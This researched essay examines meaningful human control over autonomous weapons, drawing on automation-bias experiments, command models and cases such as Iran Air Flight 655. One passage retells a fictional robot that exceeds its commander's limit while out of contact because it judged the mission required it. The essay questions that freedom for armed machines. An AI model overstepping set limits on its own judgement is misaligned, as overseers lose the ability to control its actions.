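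Bode and Watts conclude that operators have gone from actively controlling these weapons to passively supervising them, and that in some targeting decisions their control has become meaningless. Many short-range systems can fire about six seconds after detecting a target, which leaves operators almost no time to deliberate. Each upgrade took a little more of the decision away from people, and armed forces came to regard their small remaining role as normal. Bode and Watts fear that this practice will set the standard for autonomous weapons before diplomats agree on one.

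The case studies provide good evidence that human control was weak, but it is harder to say how common this is. The researchers chose their cases from disasters, and there is no matching record of operators who looked at an alarm and correctly held their fire. They acknowledge that public sources are incomplete, that forces may not use every automatic function a system has, and that crews' rules are often secret. A response time of six seconds is what a machine can do in automatic mode, not how long its operators usually take.

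Poor contact also contributed to some of the failures. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. The operator tried to get permission from a superior but could not get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic. He had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. A better connection might have prevented this. For drones that can watch a target for hours, the Kabul strike is a closer comparison than an air defence system with a six-second response.

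### Experiments on machine advice

In an experiment by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, published in 2024, volunteers acted as drone operators. They saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one of the images without its mark. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the volunteers could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they switched in most cases, although the researchers had told them that it could be wrong. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

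Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey studied time pressure by having people search X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. People performed worse with less time when they had no advice or when a computer's advice came before they inspected the image, but not when the advice came afterwards. It may therefore help to have operators form their own view first. But Holbrook's volunteers did that and random advice still misled them, so the order gives little protection when the advice is bad. In most of Rieger and Manzey's comparisons, person and computer together did worse than the computer alone.

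Workload also affects whether people notice automation failures. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues gave people three tasks in a flight simulation, one of which was to watch for failures in an automated system. People caught about a third of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, and about four-fifths when it varied. They caught nearly all of them when watching the system was their only task. A dependable targeting aid may therefore make its operators less watchful, especially if they are also steering a drone and talking on the radio.

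Training does not always stop people from over-relying on AI. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT's advice as they made their diagnoses, but half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of an AI or a human adviser. People with a little knowledge of AI were more inclined to over-rely on it than those with almost none, and this levelled off only among the most knowledgeable. A short course might therefore make operators more confident in the software without teaching them when to doubt it.

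None of these experiments tested serving drone crews, who know their equipment far better than a volunteer knows a laboratory task and face consequences that no laboratory can imitate. But similar pressures exist in war. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked for attack, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts made independent checks.

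### One operator with many machines

Armies want one person to supervise several machines. Michael Goodrich and Dan Olsen, two computer scientists, proposed a simple estimate of how many robots an operator can manage:

number of robots = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time it needs from the operator) + 1

If a drone can fly by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 60 ÷ 15 + 1, or 5, drones. If judging a target properly takes 60 seconds, the number falls to 2. These estimates assume that drones wait until the operator is free, but drones attacking targets may not.

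If each drone needs 15 seconds of its operator's attention at a random moment during a five-minute attack, ten drones need only half of the operator's time in total. But the chance that at least two need attention at once is over 99%.

| Drones | Share of the five minutes that the operator is needed | Chance that at least two need attention at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 27% |
| 5 | 25% | 67% |
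| 10 | 50% | over 99% |

As with a failed link, an attack that needs approval then has to wait, but one that the operator can only veto may go ahead before anyone has looked at it.

In the best-known field test, in 2021, DARPA had one commander direct more than 100 drones and ground robots at a military training site. Julie Adams and colleagues found that the commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but he completed the missions. He gave the swarm broad tasks, such as surveying a building, and did not have to judge whether each person it found was a lawful target. The test shows that one person can direct a swarm, which is much easier than considering each attack separately.

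### Certification instead of a last-minute check

Citing human error, Cummings, the former Navy pilot, calls meaningful human control of autonomous weapons an illusion in her article for Technology and Society. She proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. People would certify in advance that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Testers would separately have to prove that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than a human would in similar circumstances. She also wants American arms manufacturers to lose their legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents.

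Cummings gives an example from 1994, when two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The pilots were on the scene and in contact with a radar aircraft, but a controller on that aircraft who knew about the helicopters had not told the colleague speaking to the pilots. One investigation counted 130 human errors. Because people can fail this badly even when they are present, Cummings sees little reason to expect better from someone watching a screen under time pressure. If a weapon one day proves more accurate than people, she thinks armies would have a duty to use it.

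She admitted in 2019 that this day had not come, because engineers could not predict how such weapons would perform in unforeseen conditions. More tests only partly solve this. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but only in conditions like those of the trials. A different city, a new kind of camouflage or an enemy who has studied the software could invalidate that figure. Patriot, for example, would have done very well in a test against ballistic missiles alone, but in war its software failed when it encountered friendly aircraft.

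Certification and human checks also catch different mistakes. The Kabul strike supports Cummings's doubts about human judgement, but a certified missile would still have hit Ahmadi's car, because people had chosen the wrong target. Only the first part of her scheme, the approval of the target, could have saved him. A certified weapon might be better at noticing a child in the last seconds and turning away. It is reasonable to demand certification before an army trusts the software, but certification does not justify removing a person who has the time and information to catch a mistake.

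### What operators need besides a link

Bode and Watts name three conditions for human control over a particular attack, besides the ability to abort it. Operators must understand how the system reaches its decisions and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. All of this takes time, and if a weapon leaves its operator only a few seconds, a sharper picture or a faster link can't make up for the lack of it.

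Information has to come from more than one kind of source. If two Patriot batteries make the same mistake, their commander has no real check. In Ahmadi's case, a call to the aid organisation's office might have revealed who he was. Training also has to include cases where the computer is wrong. After 2003 the Army added false alarms to its Patriot training and taught crews how to query the system's classifications, but Hawley still thought the training was too short.

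Operators also need real authority to refuse. A crew whose doctrine is to engage early and trust the system can hold fire in theory, but they would be going against their training, and they might die if the missile were real. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took the decision away from Patriot crews and required its own approval for every shot. This let someone outside the battery say no, but it also made every shot depend on contact with the Air Force, and Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask for approval.

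## Can control be exercised before launch instead of during the attack?

If a person has too little time to decide during an attack, or no link through which to act on a decision, an army can try to have them decide beforehand. Planners who work on a target for weeks can consult lawyers, study maps and argue with one another, which a Patriot crew can't do in a minute. But the planners have to decide without seeing what the scene will be when the attack happens.

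### Is software a stored human decision?

A 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog defends early control under the heading "Autonomous control is human control". Posts there do not state the organisation's own position. The argument runs as follows:

1. People write the software that runs an autonomous weapon, including any procedure by which it learns.
2. Unless something malfunctions, that software determines everything the weapon does, including whether it attacks.
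3. If people chose the procedure that a weapon follows, the weapon is under human control, whether or not anyone can intervene.
4. An autonomous weapon is therefore under human control even when it is out of contact.

On this view, an army that uses an autonomous weapon still relies on human decisions, but people make them earlier and often in more general terms. The decision might be "attack any tank in this valley before noon" rather than "attack that truck".

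The second premise is doubtful because software determines only how the weapon responds to its sensor readings, and those readings depend on the surroundings. A programmer who writes "attack objects of this shape" does not know that a farmer will park a machine of that shape in the valley. The third premise is too broad. It implies that a landmine is under human control when a child steps on it ten years later, because people designed its trigger and chose where to bury it.

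The post avoids this result by adding the condition that armies should rely on such weapons only as far as they can show that the weapons will keep to the commander's intent and the law. A mine in a field where children play would fail this condition, and a drone searching a crowded city might too.

One reader objected in the comments that programmers can't control what a machine learns after they have finished with it. The reply was that developers must limit in advance what it can learn, and must test the learning software like any other. The reply did not settle whether a weapon needs a new legal review each time it learns something significant. Another reader asked whether a programmer's choices about software can stand in for the judgement that a particular object is a military target. The programmer is usually not the person who launches the weapon, so if commanders do not understand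 what the software will do, the human decision stored in it is someone else's rather than theirs.

### Advance control directives

Kate Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, has a proposal for giving commanders that understanding. Her chapter has the same main title as the later paper by Hepworth and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, but makes a different proposal. She takes her model from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive that states which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. Before a mission, a commander would similarly sign an advance control directive, which states what a machine may and may not do while nobody can intervene. Her argument has these steps:

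1. People are responsible for an action only if they decide freely, understand the situation and are capable of making the decision.
2. Careful deliberation takes time, and training cannot speed it up to match a machine.
3. People can deliberate in advance and remain responsible for what follows, as a gardener feels responsible at harvest for what they planted six months earlier.
4. A commander who has prepared thoroughly and signed a directive can therefore be responsible for what the machine does under it, even out of contact.

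Preparation would take many hours in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers. They would slow down a simulated cyber defence until people could examine each decision, and speed up a long undersea patrol so that their attention did not wander. The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather covered, the missions allowed, how much risk the commander accepts, and who is responsible for each function. Once out of contact, the machine would compare its sensor readings with the scenarios in the directive and act within the limits set there. It would send a record when the link returned.

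Devitt acknowledges the weakness of her model. Patients have written advance care directives since the 1970s, and these have helped some groups, such as people with dementia, but she cites extensive evidence that they often make no difference to the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and no advance conversation covers every combination of illness and treatment. She warns that anyone who wants to send autonomous machines into a confusing conflict should take this record seriously. She responds that engineers can restrict a machine to the few functions people can plan for, and that the machine cannot change its mind about the agreement.

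A machine that can't revise its instructions will keep to its limits, but it will also carry out those instructions after the reasons for them have gone. When a hospital patient has an advance directive, a doctor or relative at the bedside can notice that it doesn't fit the situation. Nobody is in that position with a weapon that has no link. Patients also accept the risks of a directive for themselves, whereas people living near a target haven't consented to the risks of an attack.

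The directive also depends on the commander having good information. She argues that a commander who gets only some of the relevant facts from officials is not free enough in the decision to be morally responsible for it. By that standard, a manufacturer that hides its software's error rate would undermine the directive.

Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, the army should have a directive that explains why. She does not claim that the directive makes an attack right. Her less controversial examples are robots that search for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and automatic cyber defence. She leaves open whether autonomous machines are predictable enough to satisfy the legal and ethical objections. Her proposal is therefore a good way to make a named person prepare and take responsibility, but signing a directive does not make it easier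 to predict what will happen.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues look to the way officers direct other people. In mission command, which goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army and is now NATO's overarching philosophy of command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and the result it should achieve. Subordinates choose the method, within limits on how much risk they may take. If they lose radio contact, they can carry on because they know what the commander wants. The paper's case for treating machines in a similar way, which it calls meaningful human command, comes down to this:

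1. Constant supervision needs a constant link, which an enemy can attack, and it sacrifices the speed for which armies want autonomous machines.
2. Armies already hold commanders responsible for subordinates whom they do not watch or steer.
3. A machine can act on a commander's purpose if engineers have tested and certified it within set limits.
4. A commander can therefore remain responsible for a machine without supervising it constantly.

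The first two premises are fairly safe, but the third is not. In 2020 Robert Bunker, an American security analyst, examined which principles of mission command a machine could follow. He ruled out mutual trust and gave mixed verdicts on shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative (acting independently to achieve the commander's purpose). Hepworth and colleagues also rule out trust but say machines can follow the other four, though they define "understanding" and "initiative" more narrowly than they would for a person. They base this on a review of research and on a fictional story, which can illustrate the idea but not test it.

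In the story, a ground robot carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The robot tries to send a message but is in a communications dead zone. It takes the detour anyway, because the purpose of the mission is to save the soldier. The commander approves the detour once the message gets through.

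A human driver would probably have done the same, but this freedom would be alarming if the robot were carrying a gun. If it could exceed its limits whenever it was out of contact and its purpose seemed to require it, it might leave its assigned area to pursue a vehicle. No person could then enforce the limits. An armed robot would need some limits that it could never relax, whatever its mission. The paper calls for ethical and legal guardrails, but the story does not show which limits those would be.

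A detailed directive that lists permitted actions makes a machine predictable, but it is of little use once events depart from the list. Devitt herself mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led the British to disaster. A general statement of purpose still applies when events change, but the more freedom it gives the machine, the less the commander can know about what it will do. Hepworth and colleagues accept this uncertainty. They think it may be impossible to predict every action, and want engineers to shape the machine's choices through constraints and preferences instead.

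### Three roles for people

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, start from what people are supposed to contribute. They derive three roles from the laws of war, international criminal law and human dignity, and argue that control is meaningful only if people fill all of them:

- The fail-safe actor prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing them excessive harm.
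- The accountability attractor is someone whom a court could hold criminally responsible if the weapon did something that would be a war crime.
- The moral agency enactor ensures that a person, not a device, takes decisions about other people's lives, bodies and property.

Of these, the fail-safe role is the hardest to fill before launch. Engineers can build automatic safeguards against errors they expect, such as a drone losing sight of its target, but a human fail-safe is there for errors they don't expect. Researchers trying to fool image software have made it classify school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles, which no person would do. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a weapon could make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average and still make a disastrous one that any soldier would have avoided. To catch such a mistake, or to carry out the legal duty to cancel an attack that turns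 out to be unlawful, a person far from the weapon needs a communication link to see what is happening and stop the weapon.

A defender of early control can reply that commanders also act as a fail-safe when they refuse to launch, or launch only where an error would hurt no civilians. If a missile mistakes a wave for a ship in an empty sea, only the missile is lost. This reply works for empty seas, but such control protects people by keeping them out of reach of the weapon's errors, so the commander has to be sure that nobody is there.

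Accountability does not need a link, since a signature can show who ordered the launch. But international criminal law usually requires intent or knowledge. If the software makes an error that nobody could have foreseen, the commander has a defence, and so do the programmer and the tester, who each had only a small part in the decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject having the state pay for the damage instead, because compensation does not punish anyone or condemn the act as a crime.

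Whether a person remains the moral agent behind an attack depends largely on how precisely they specified the target. The Dutch government has taken the view that commanders can exercise meaningful control while planning an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this may work to some extent against a known target, but not for a weapon that waits for targets to appear. In their view, an officer who fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks has still chosen the targets, even if the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. If the officer only draws a box on a map and the missile searches inside it for something to hit, they think the weapon has in effect made the decision. They would accept such a box only if it covered so small an area and so short a time that one could reliably trace each choice of target to a person.

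Limits set before launch were not enough for Britain's use of the Brimstone missile in Afghanistan. An early version could operate only by searching for targets by itself, inside a box that people set before launch. This did not meet the rules of engagement for the war, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a laser-guided mode that lets a person select the target.

### When limits can replace supervision

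The 2020 study by SIPRI and the ICRC proposes combining limits on the weapon, limits on its environment, and supervision by a person who can intervene. Limits on the weapon can cover its targets, area, running time and effects, and can include making it deactivate itself. Limits on the environment can include keeping the weapon away from civilians and keeping civilians out of the area where it operates.

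These measures can partly replace one another because they all deal with uncertainty about what the weapon will strike. Limits that reduce this uncertainty leave fewer surprises for a supervisor to catch.

Suppose a commander reduces a weapon's permitted search from 100 square kilometres for two hours to 1 square kilometre for 10 minutes. The area multiplied by the time falls from 200 square-kilometre-hours to 1/6, a factor of 1,200. If civilians appeared evenly across the area and over time, the number likely to appear during the search would fall by the same factor. Civilians are not spread evenly in practice, and a single square kilometre around a market is more dangerous than a hundred in the desert, so the commander has to consider where the search area is as well as how large it is.

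SIPRI and the ICRC find that a commander may reasonably rely on limits set before launch when the targets are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles, and will remain so for as long as the weapon operates. A bridge is a lawful target only while destroying it offers a military advantage, and that can change after launch. A house used by soldiers can likewise stop being a lawful target once they leave. For such targets, someone has to keep checking the surroundings in real time.

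Controls on the environment can also fail without the weapon detecting it. Armed forces use radio to warn civilian aircraft and ships away from areas where autonomous defences are active. They have marked minefields with fences and warning signs, but these protected civilians so poorly that in 1997 many countries agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. Better monitoring would not be enough by itself. A patrol that sees a family walk into a drone's search area can try to warn them, but it cannot stop the attack without a link to the drone.

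The study concludes that human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. Like Grounded Curiosity, it insists on control at the point of use. Use begins when someone activates the weapon, so an informed decision at that moment counts as control at the point of use, even without a constant link afterwards. An engineer's decision years earlier can't replace it, because the engineer knew nothing about the particular attack.

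### Kwik's five elements

In 2022 the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik divided meaningful human control into five elements: awareness, weaponeering (matching the weapon and its settings to the target), context control, prediction and accountability. People can provide each element before launch, but a live link adds to all of them.

| Element | What people can do before launch | What a live link adds |
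|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Learn how the weapon works, where it fails and what the situation is | News of changes in the situation |
| Weaponeering | Choose a suitable weapon and settings | A chance to change some settings in flight |
| Context control | Restrict the place, time and conditions of the attack | A chance to shrink the area or end the attack early |
| Prediction | Judge what the weapon will probably do there | A chance to act if the judgement was wrong |
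| Accountability | Record who decided, and why | Evidence of what happened, even if the weapon is destroyed |

A submarine crew that fires a torpedo at a warship on the open sea may have all five without a link. They know the weapon and the target, nothing else is nearby, and they can predict the result with some confidence. If an army releases a drone to look for pickup trucks in a town, the commander's awareness starts to go out of date at once, which makes the prediction less reliable. Weaponeering and context control cannot fully make up for this where civilians drive the same kind of truck.

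Relying on control before launch also makes accountability harder. An attack drone usually destroys its records when it explodes, so unless it has transmitted them, investigators may have only the wreckage and the launch order. They could establish who sent the drone, but perhaps not whether it attacked what that person expected it to attack.

### A soldier out of radio contact

A patrol that loses its radio is still under command. Its members know their orders and the law, and nobody requires them to stop fighting until the radio works again. *Meaningful Human Command* relies on a comparison between such a patrol and a drone or robot that has lost its link, so it matters what soldiers contribute beyond their orders.

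Suppose a patrol has orders to destroy a truck that brings ammunition to a farmhouse every evening. The soldiers lose contact with headquarters, and that evening the truck arrives full of wounded people. Their orders do not cover this, but any soldier who sees the stretchers understands that the situation has changed. A machine would hold its fire only if someone had foreseen this and written a test for it, and the software then recognised the wounded. SIPRI and the ICRC make a similar point about surrender. Engineers might program a weapon not to fire when it detects a white flag, but it would still lack a person's ability to adapt to circumstances.

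Soldiers can also disobey an unlawful order, or show mercy when the law would allow them to shoot, for instance by sparing an enemy who is washing in a river. A weapon that aborts an attack is following programmed instructions. That may save just as many lives in the cases its programmers thought of, but no one on the scene could object to the instructions themselves.

After an attack, a court can ask soldiers what they saw and why they fired, and can imprison them. A machine's sensors may provide a more accurate record than a frightened soldier's memory. But punishing a machine makes no sense, so the people who designed it or sent it have to be held responsible.

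People in combat become exhausted and angry, and some have killed civilians in revenge when no officer was there to stop them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than people do, because they have no such emotions and engineers could program them to be more cautious about firing. He also described the remaining technical problems as daunting, including distinguishing lawful targets from everything else.

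An artillery shell may be a better comparison for defenders of early control. Gunners cannot call a shell back, and few people would say they have no control over it. But they choose where it will land, and it usually arrives within a minute or two. A drone that searches for targets is also out of contact, but it has to choose what to attack, as a soldier does, and unlike a soldier it cannot recognise when its orders no longer make sense.

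### Prediction and judgement

Much of the dispute is about how well people can predict an attack's effects when they launch it. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes this precise by defining a commander as controlling an outcome if some order would produce it in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur in those situations without the order.

An order to attack a lone warship at sea nearly meets this definition. In a town, the same kind of order might lead a weapon to destroy a tank one evening and a bus the next, even though the two evenings looked alike to the commander. It is hard to know which situations are relevantly similar. If the software mistakes buses for tanks only in low sunlight, the commander may not know that sunlight is relevant.

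The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks conscientious commanders can deal with the problem by using autonomous weapons only where the weapons can recognise when killing is permissible. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that commanders can tell whether they are in such a place once the fighting becomes confused. Experiments could narrow this disagreement. Before exercises in open country and in a mock town, commanders could write down what they expect a weapon to hit and what it should leave alone, and testers could compare their answers with the results. This would measure how well commanders foresee what a weapon will do, which ordinary accuracy tests do not measure.

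Even with better predictions, people would still disagree about whether a person must judge each attack. At the workshop behind the 2020 study, SIPRI and the ICRC found two schools of thought. One holds that only technology limits autonomy, so a more sophisticated weapon needs less control from its user during an attack. The other holds that the laws of war require people to make judgements about values and context, however good the weapon is. If a weapon never struck an unlawful target, the first school would have little reason to insist on supervision, but the second would still object that no person had weighed the deaths against the military gain.

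The ICRC blog post allows that human dignity might be a reason to keep people involved, but treats this as separate from control. If that is right, respect for the people under attack could require a link even when control does not.

Requiring human judgement for each attack means defining what counts as one attack. SIPRI and the ICRC consider that an attack starts when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers anyone in its area who fits its target profile. According to another interpretation, an attack starts whenever the weapon detects or selects a target. If activation starts the attack, one decision at launch can cover everything the weapon goes on to strike, but may involve very little judgement about any particular target. For example, an officer who orders the sinking of one ship has made a judgement about that ship, but one who releases ten drones over a district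 for six hours has made no judgement about the individual people the drones will find there.

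## Why may a frigate's missile defence fire by itself when a tank gun in a city may not?

Early control may be enough for one weapon but not for another. Sauer compares a frigate's combat direction system, which connects the ship's radar to its missiles and guns, with a main battle tank's gun that has AI added to speed up targeting. He argues that people can keep control of the frigate's system even while it selects and engages targets by itself. To keep meaningful control of the tank gun in a city, he thinks a person would have to trigger every shell.

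The frigate's system may fire by itself only if its designers have limited it to incoming anti-ship missiles, the crew uses its autonomous mode only for brief periods, and the ship is in the uncluttered surroundings of the sea. In the tank, the person at the trigger must know enough about the situation to make an informed decision, and not just fire when the computer prompts them to.

### How the two weapons differ

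Sauer does not describe his tank as uncrewed. The gunner of an ordinary main battle tank sits inside it, so the crew don't need a radio link to control the gun. The frigate's crew are also aboard, and they let the system fire by itself because they don't have time to control each shot, not because they lack contact with it. A remotely operated turret is a different case because its gunner sits somewhere else.

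| | Frigate's missile defence | Gun on a crewed tank in a city | Remotely operated turret in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Missiles, with nobody aboard | Vehicles, buildings and people | Vehicles, buildings and people |
| Surroundings | Open sea, with little to confuse the software | Streets where civilians live | Streets where civilians live |
| Time in autonomous mode | Brief periods | None | None |
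| Time to decide | Seconds, or a minute or so | Often seconds, sometimes minutes | The same, less the delay on the link |
| Where the people in control sit | Aboard | Aboard | Elsewhere |

Sauer thinks the important question is which targets a system attacks. He sees no humanitarian concern in a defence that destroys only incoming munitions, and such a defence protects the people aboard. The debate about autonomous weapons began with worries about machines that target humans.

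The type of target also determines how hard the software's task is. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Phalanx, the ship's gun, checks whether an object on its radar is getting closer, whether its predicted path leads to the ship, and whether its speed is within a set range. A radar can measure all of this, but it can't measure whether a man in a doorway is a fighter or whether he is trying to surrender. In an interview with the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, Sauer said he expected a gun turret with image recognition, made by the Russian company Kalashnikov, to have difficulty telling soldiers from civilians. Better image recognition may help a turret detect a rifle, but it helps less with judging what the person holding it is about to do.

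A tank crew ambushed in a street may have as little time as the frigate's crew, but Sauer still wants a person to fire the gun. Time pressure explains why an army would want a machine to take over, but in his comparison it does not justify autonomy unless the target and surroundings are also suitable.

### How long the frigate's crew have

Many anti-ship missiles fly just above the waves to stay below the horizon for as long as possible. The horizon formula for radio links also works for radar. A radar 25 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres from a distance of

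4.12 × (√25 + √5) ≈ 30 km

At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship about 99 seconds later. At 900 metres per second, it takes about 33 seconds.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar and software take 6 seconds to calculate the missile's path, and the crew want to destroy it at least 5 km from the ship. An interceptor averaging 900 metres per second needs about 5.6 seconds to fly that far.

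| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 99 s | 33 s |
| From the horizon to 5 km from the ship | 83 s | 28 s |
| Left for a human decision | 71 s | 16 s |
| Left for each decision if eight missiles arrive together | 9 s | 2 s |

An officer has more than a minute to approve a shot at one slow missile, so the system doesn't need to fire by itself. With eight fast missiles, the officer could do little more than approve each shot. Sauer's limit to brief periods still allows autonomous fire in such cases, because a crew can switch to autonomous mode when they expect a heavy attack and switch back afterwards. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that on Aegis, the combat system of many American warships, crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

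Guns have even less time, because they are the last defence if the interceptors miss. In January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a cruise missile about a mile from the ship, fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers a mile in just over 5 seconds. Sauer's earlier article for the Arms Control Association, *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, describes such weapons as a response to attacks that leave no time for a human decision.

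The crew can stop their own weapon without a radio link, but a link may give them the time they need to think before using it. A helicopter with a radar at 1,000 metres could detect the same low-flying missile from nearly 140 km. At 900 metres per second, the missile would take about 155 seconds to cover that distance. If the helicopter sends its radar data to the ship, the officers gain about two minutes. If jamming breaks that link, they are back to 33 seconds.

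### How quickly a decision goes out of date

The scene may change between a decision to fire and the weapon's impact. Suppose relevant changes occur at random, at an average rate of λ per minute. A relevant change is one that would make a careful person hold fire, such as a child running into the street. The chance that no such change has occurred after t minutes is

e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. The rates in this table are invented for illustration.

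| Place | Relevant changes | Time since the decision | Chance that nothing relevant has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 1 per 100 minutes | 5 minutes | e^(−0.05) ≈ 95% |
| City street | 2 per minute | 30 seconds | e^(−1) ≈ 37% |

The frigate's officers can switch on the autonomous mode for five minutes, and their decision will very probably still be sound at the end. But if a tank commander approves 30 seconds of automatic fire in the street, the scene will probably have changed so much by the last shell that the commander would no longer approve firing it.

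By the same formula, the chance that nothing relevant has changed stays at 95% or more for about five minutes after a decision at sea, but for only 1.5 seconds in the street. A tank gun usually takes several seconds to reload, so an approval for one shell is out of date before the next is ready. This is a good reason to require a separate decision for every shell.

The requirement can't be applied quite literally to faster guns. Type-X, a 12-tonne uncrewed vehicle in development by the Estonian manufacturer Milrem Robotics, can carry an autocannon, according to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Autonomy in weapons systems*. An autocannon that fires 200 shells a minute fires five in 1.5 seconds. Nobody can make five informed decisions in that time, but one decision for each short burst at one target would serve the same purpose.

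Real changes are less regular than the formula assumes. The first shot may send people running out of buildings, so a street may change most just after a gun opens fire. A gunner who watches continuously can also notice a bus approaching before it becomes a reason to stop firing.

### A turret with its gunner elsewhere

Sauer's standard implies that a remotely operated turret, which he does not discuss, may fire only if its link is good at the moment of each shot. The link must carry a picture sharp and recent enough for an informed decision, and carry the order back before that decision is out of date.

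Suppose a gunner inside the tank needs 1 second to react, and the shell takes half a second to reach its target. At the invented rate for the street, something relevant has a 5% chance of changing in those 1.5 seconds. A link with a total delay of 1.5 seconds doubles the time to 3 seconds and raises the chance to about 10%. Even if a remote gunner aims just as accurately, they are more likely to hit someone who wasn't in the image they saw.

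The rule would make some robots nearly useless in cities. The Uran-9's link reportedly reached only a few hundred metres among low buildings, so under this rule it would often have had to hold its fire. The enemy might then destroy it. It has no crew, but soldiers relying on its gun would be in greater danger, so a commander should not make their safety depend on an armed robot where the link is likely to fail.

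A crew inside a tank may not know what is happening around them. With the hatches closed, they see the street through cameras and periscopes, and smoke or a wall can hide most of it. A remote gunner who also has video from a drone overhead may know more than they do. Sauer asks how much the person at the trigger knows, so a remote gunner with a good link could meet his standard where a crew inside a tank would not.

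### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, but its captain decided to fire, so the weapon did not act by itself. The case raises the question of whether having a person decide to fire is enough of a safeguard, and whether a warship at sea is always in the simple surroundings that Sauer describes.

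Bode and Watts trace part of the explanation to an attack 14 months earlier. The frigate USS Stark had observed an Iraqi aircraft for about an hour, and its captain had decided not to engage. The aircraft hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. American commanders in the region then received more freedom to fire. Bode and Watts give this account of the attack on the airliner:

1. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both civilian and military aircraft used. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47.
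2. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter. They sent warnings and treated the lack of an answer as a sign of hostility, but the pilot was probably not listening to those channels.
3. Aegis had labelled the airliner as track 4474, then automatically changed the number to 4131. The old number went to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change.
4. The crew told the captain that the airliner was descending, although it was climbing. Bode and Watts attribute this mainly to the change of number and the way Aegis displayed its data. A senior air defence officer could have seen the correct altitude on the display but did not check it.
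5. At 10:51 the captain decided to fire.

The crew launched two missiles when the airliner was 9 miles away, according to Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, initially said that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but the inquiry found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, as Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports. A memorandum at the front of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) approved the findings and asked US Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure.

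A nearby frigate, USS Sides, exchanged data with the Vincennes in real time. The two ships had the same radar data, but their captains reached opposite conclusions. The captain of the Sides held fire because the aircraft did not behave like a fighter. Specialists on the Sides identified the airliner's civilian transponder code almost at the moment the Vincennes launched its missiles.

The crew of the Vincennes had about four minutes to decide, compared with 33 seconds in the calculation for a fast missile. That was still too little time, because they were fighting gunboats, had never used Aegis in combat and had wrong information about the airliner's altitude. A person made the decision to fire, but this was little protection without the awareness that Sauer requires. A system restricted to objects flying just above the water would probably have ignored an airliner at 10,000 feet. But such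 restrictions can also fail, as when the British Tornado matched Patriot's criteria for a missile.

### Missile defence in crowded waters

The Strait of Hormuz was crowded in 1988, with gunboats on the water, airliners overhead and an airport nearby that military and civilian aircraft shared. Because a frigate may pass through waters like these, its permission to fire by itself can't last for a whole voyage. A captain might use the autonomous mode far out at sea and need to switch it off before entering a strait.

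The list of targets may have to change too. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that Phalanx can attack fast boats when it is on a ship, while Centurion, the land version, can attack only incoming projectiles. They think the main reason is that mistakes and stray fire are more dangerous on land. But mistakes can happen at sea too, because a small boat heading quickly towards a warship could be carrying either explosives or a family. Sauer's example covers only missiles, so it does not apply to a crew who let the gun fire at boats by itself.

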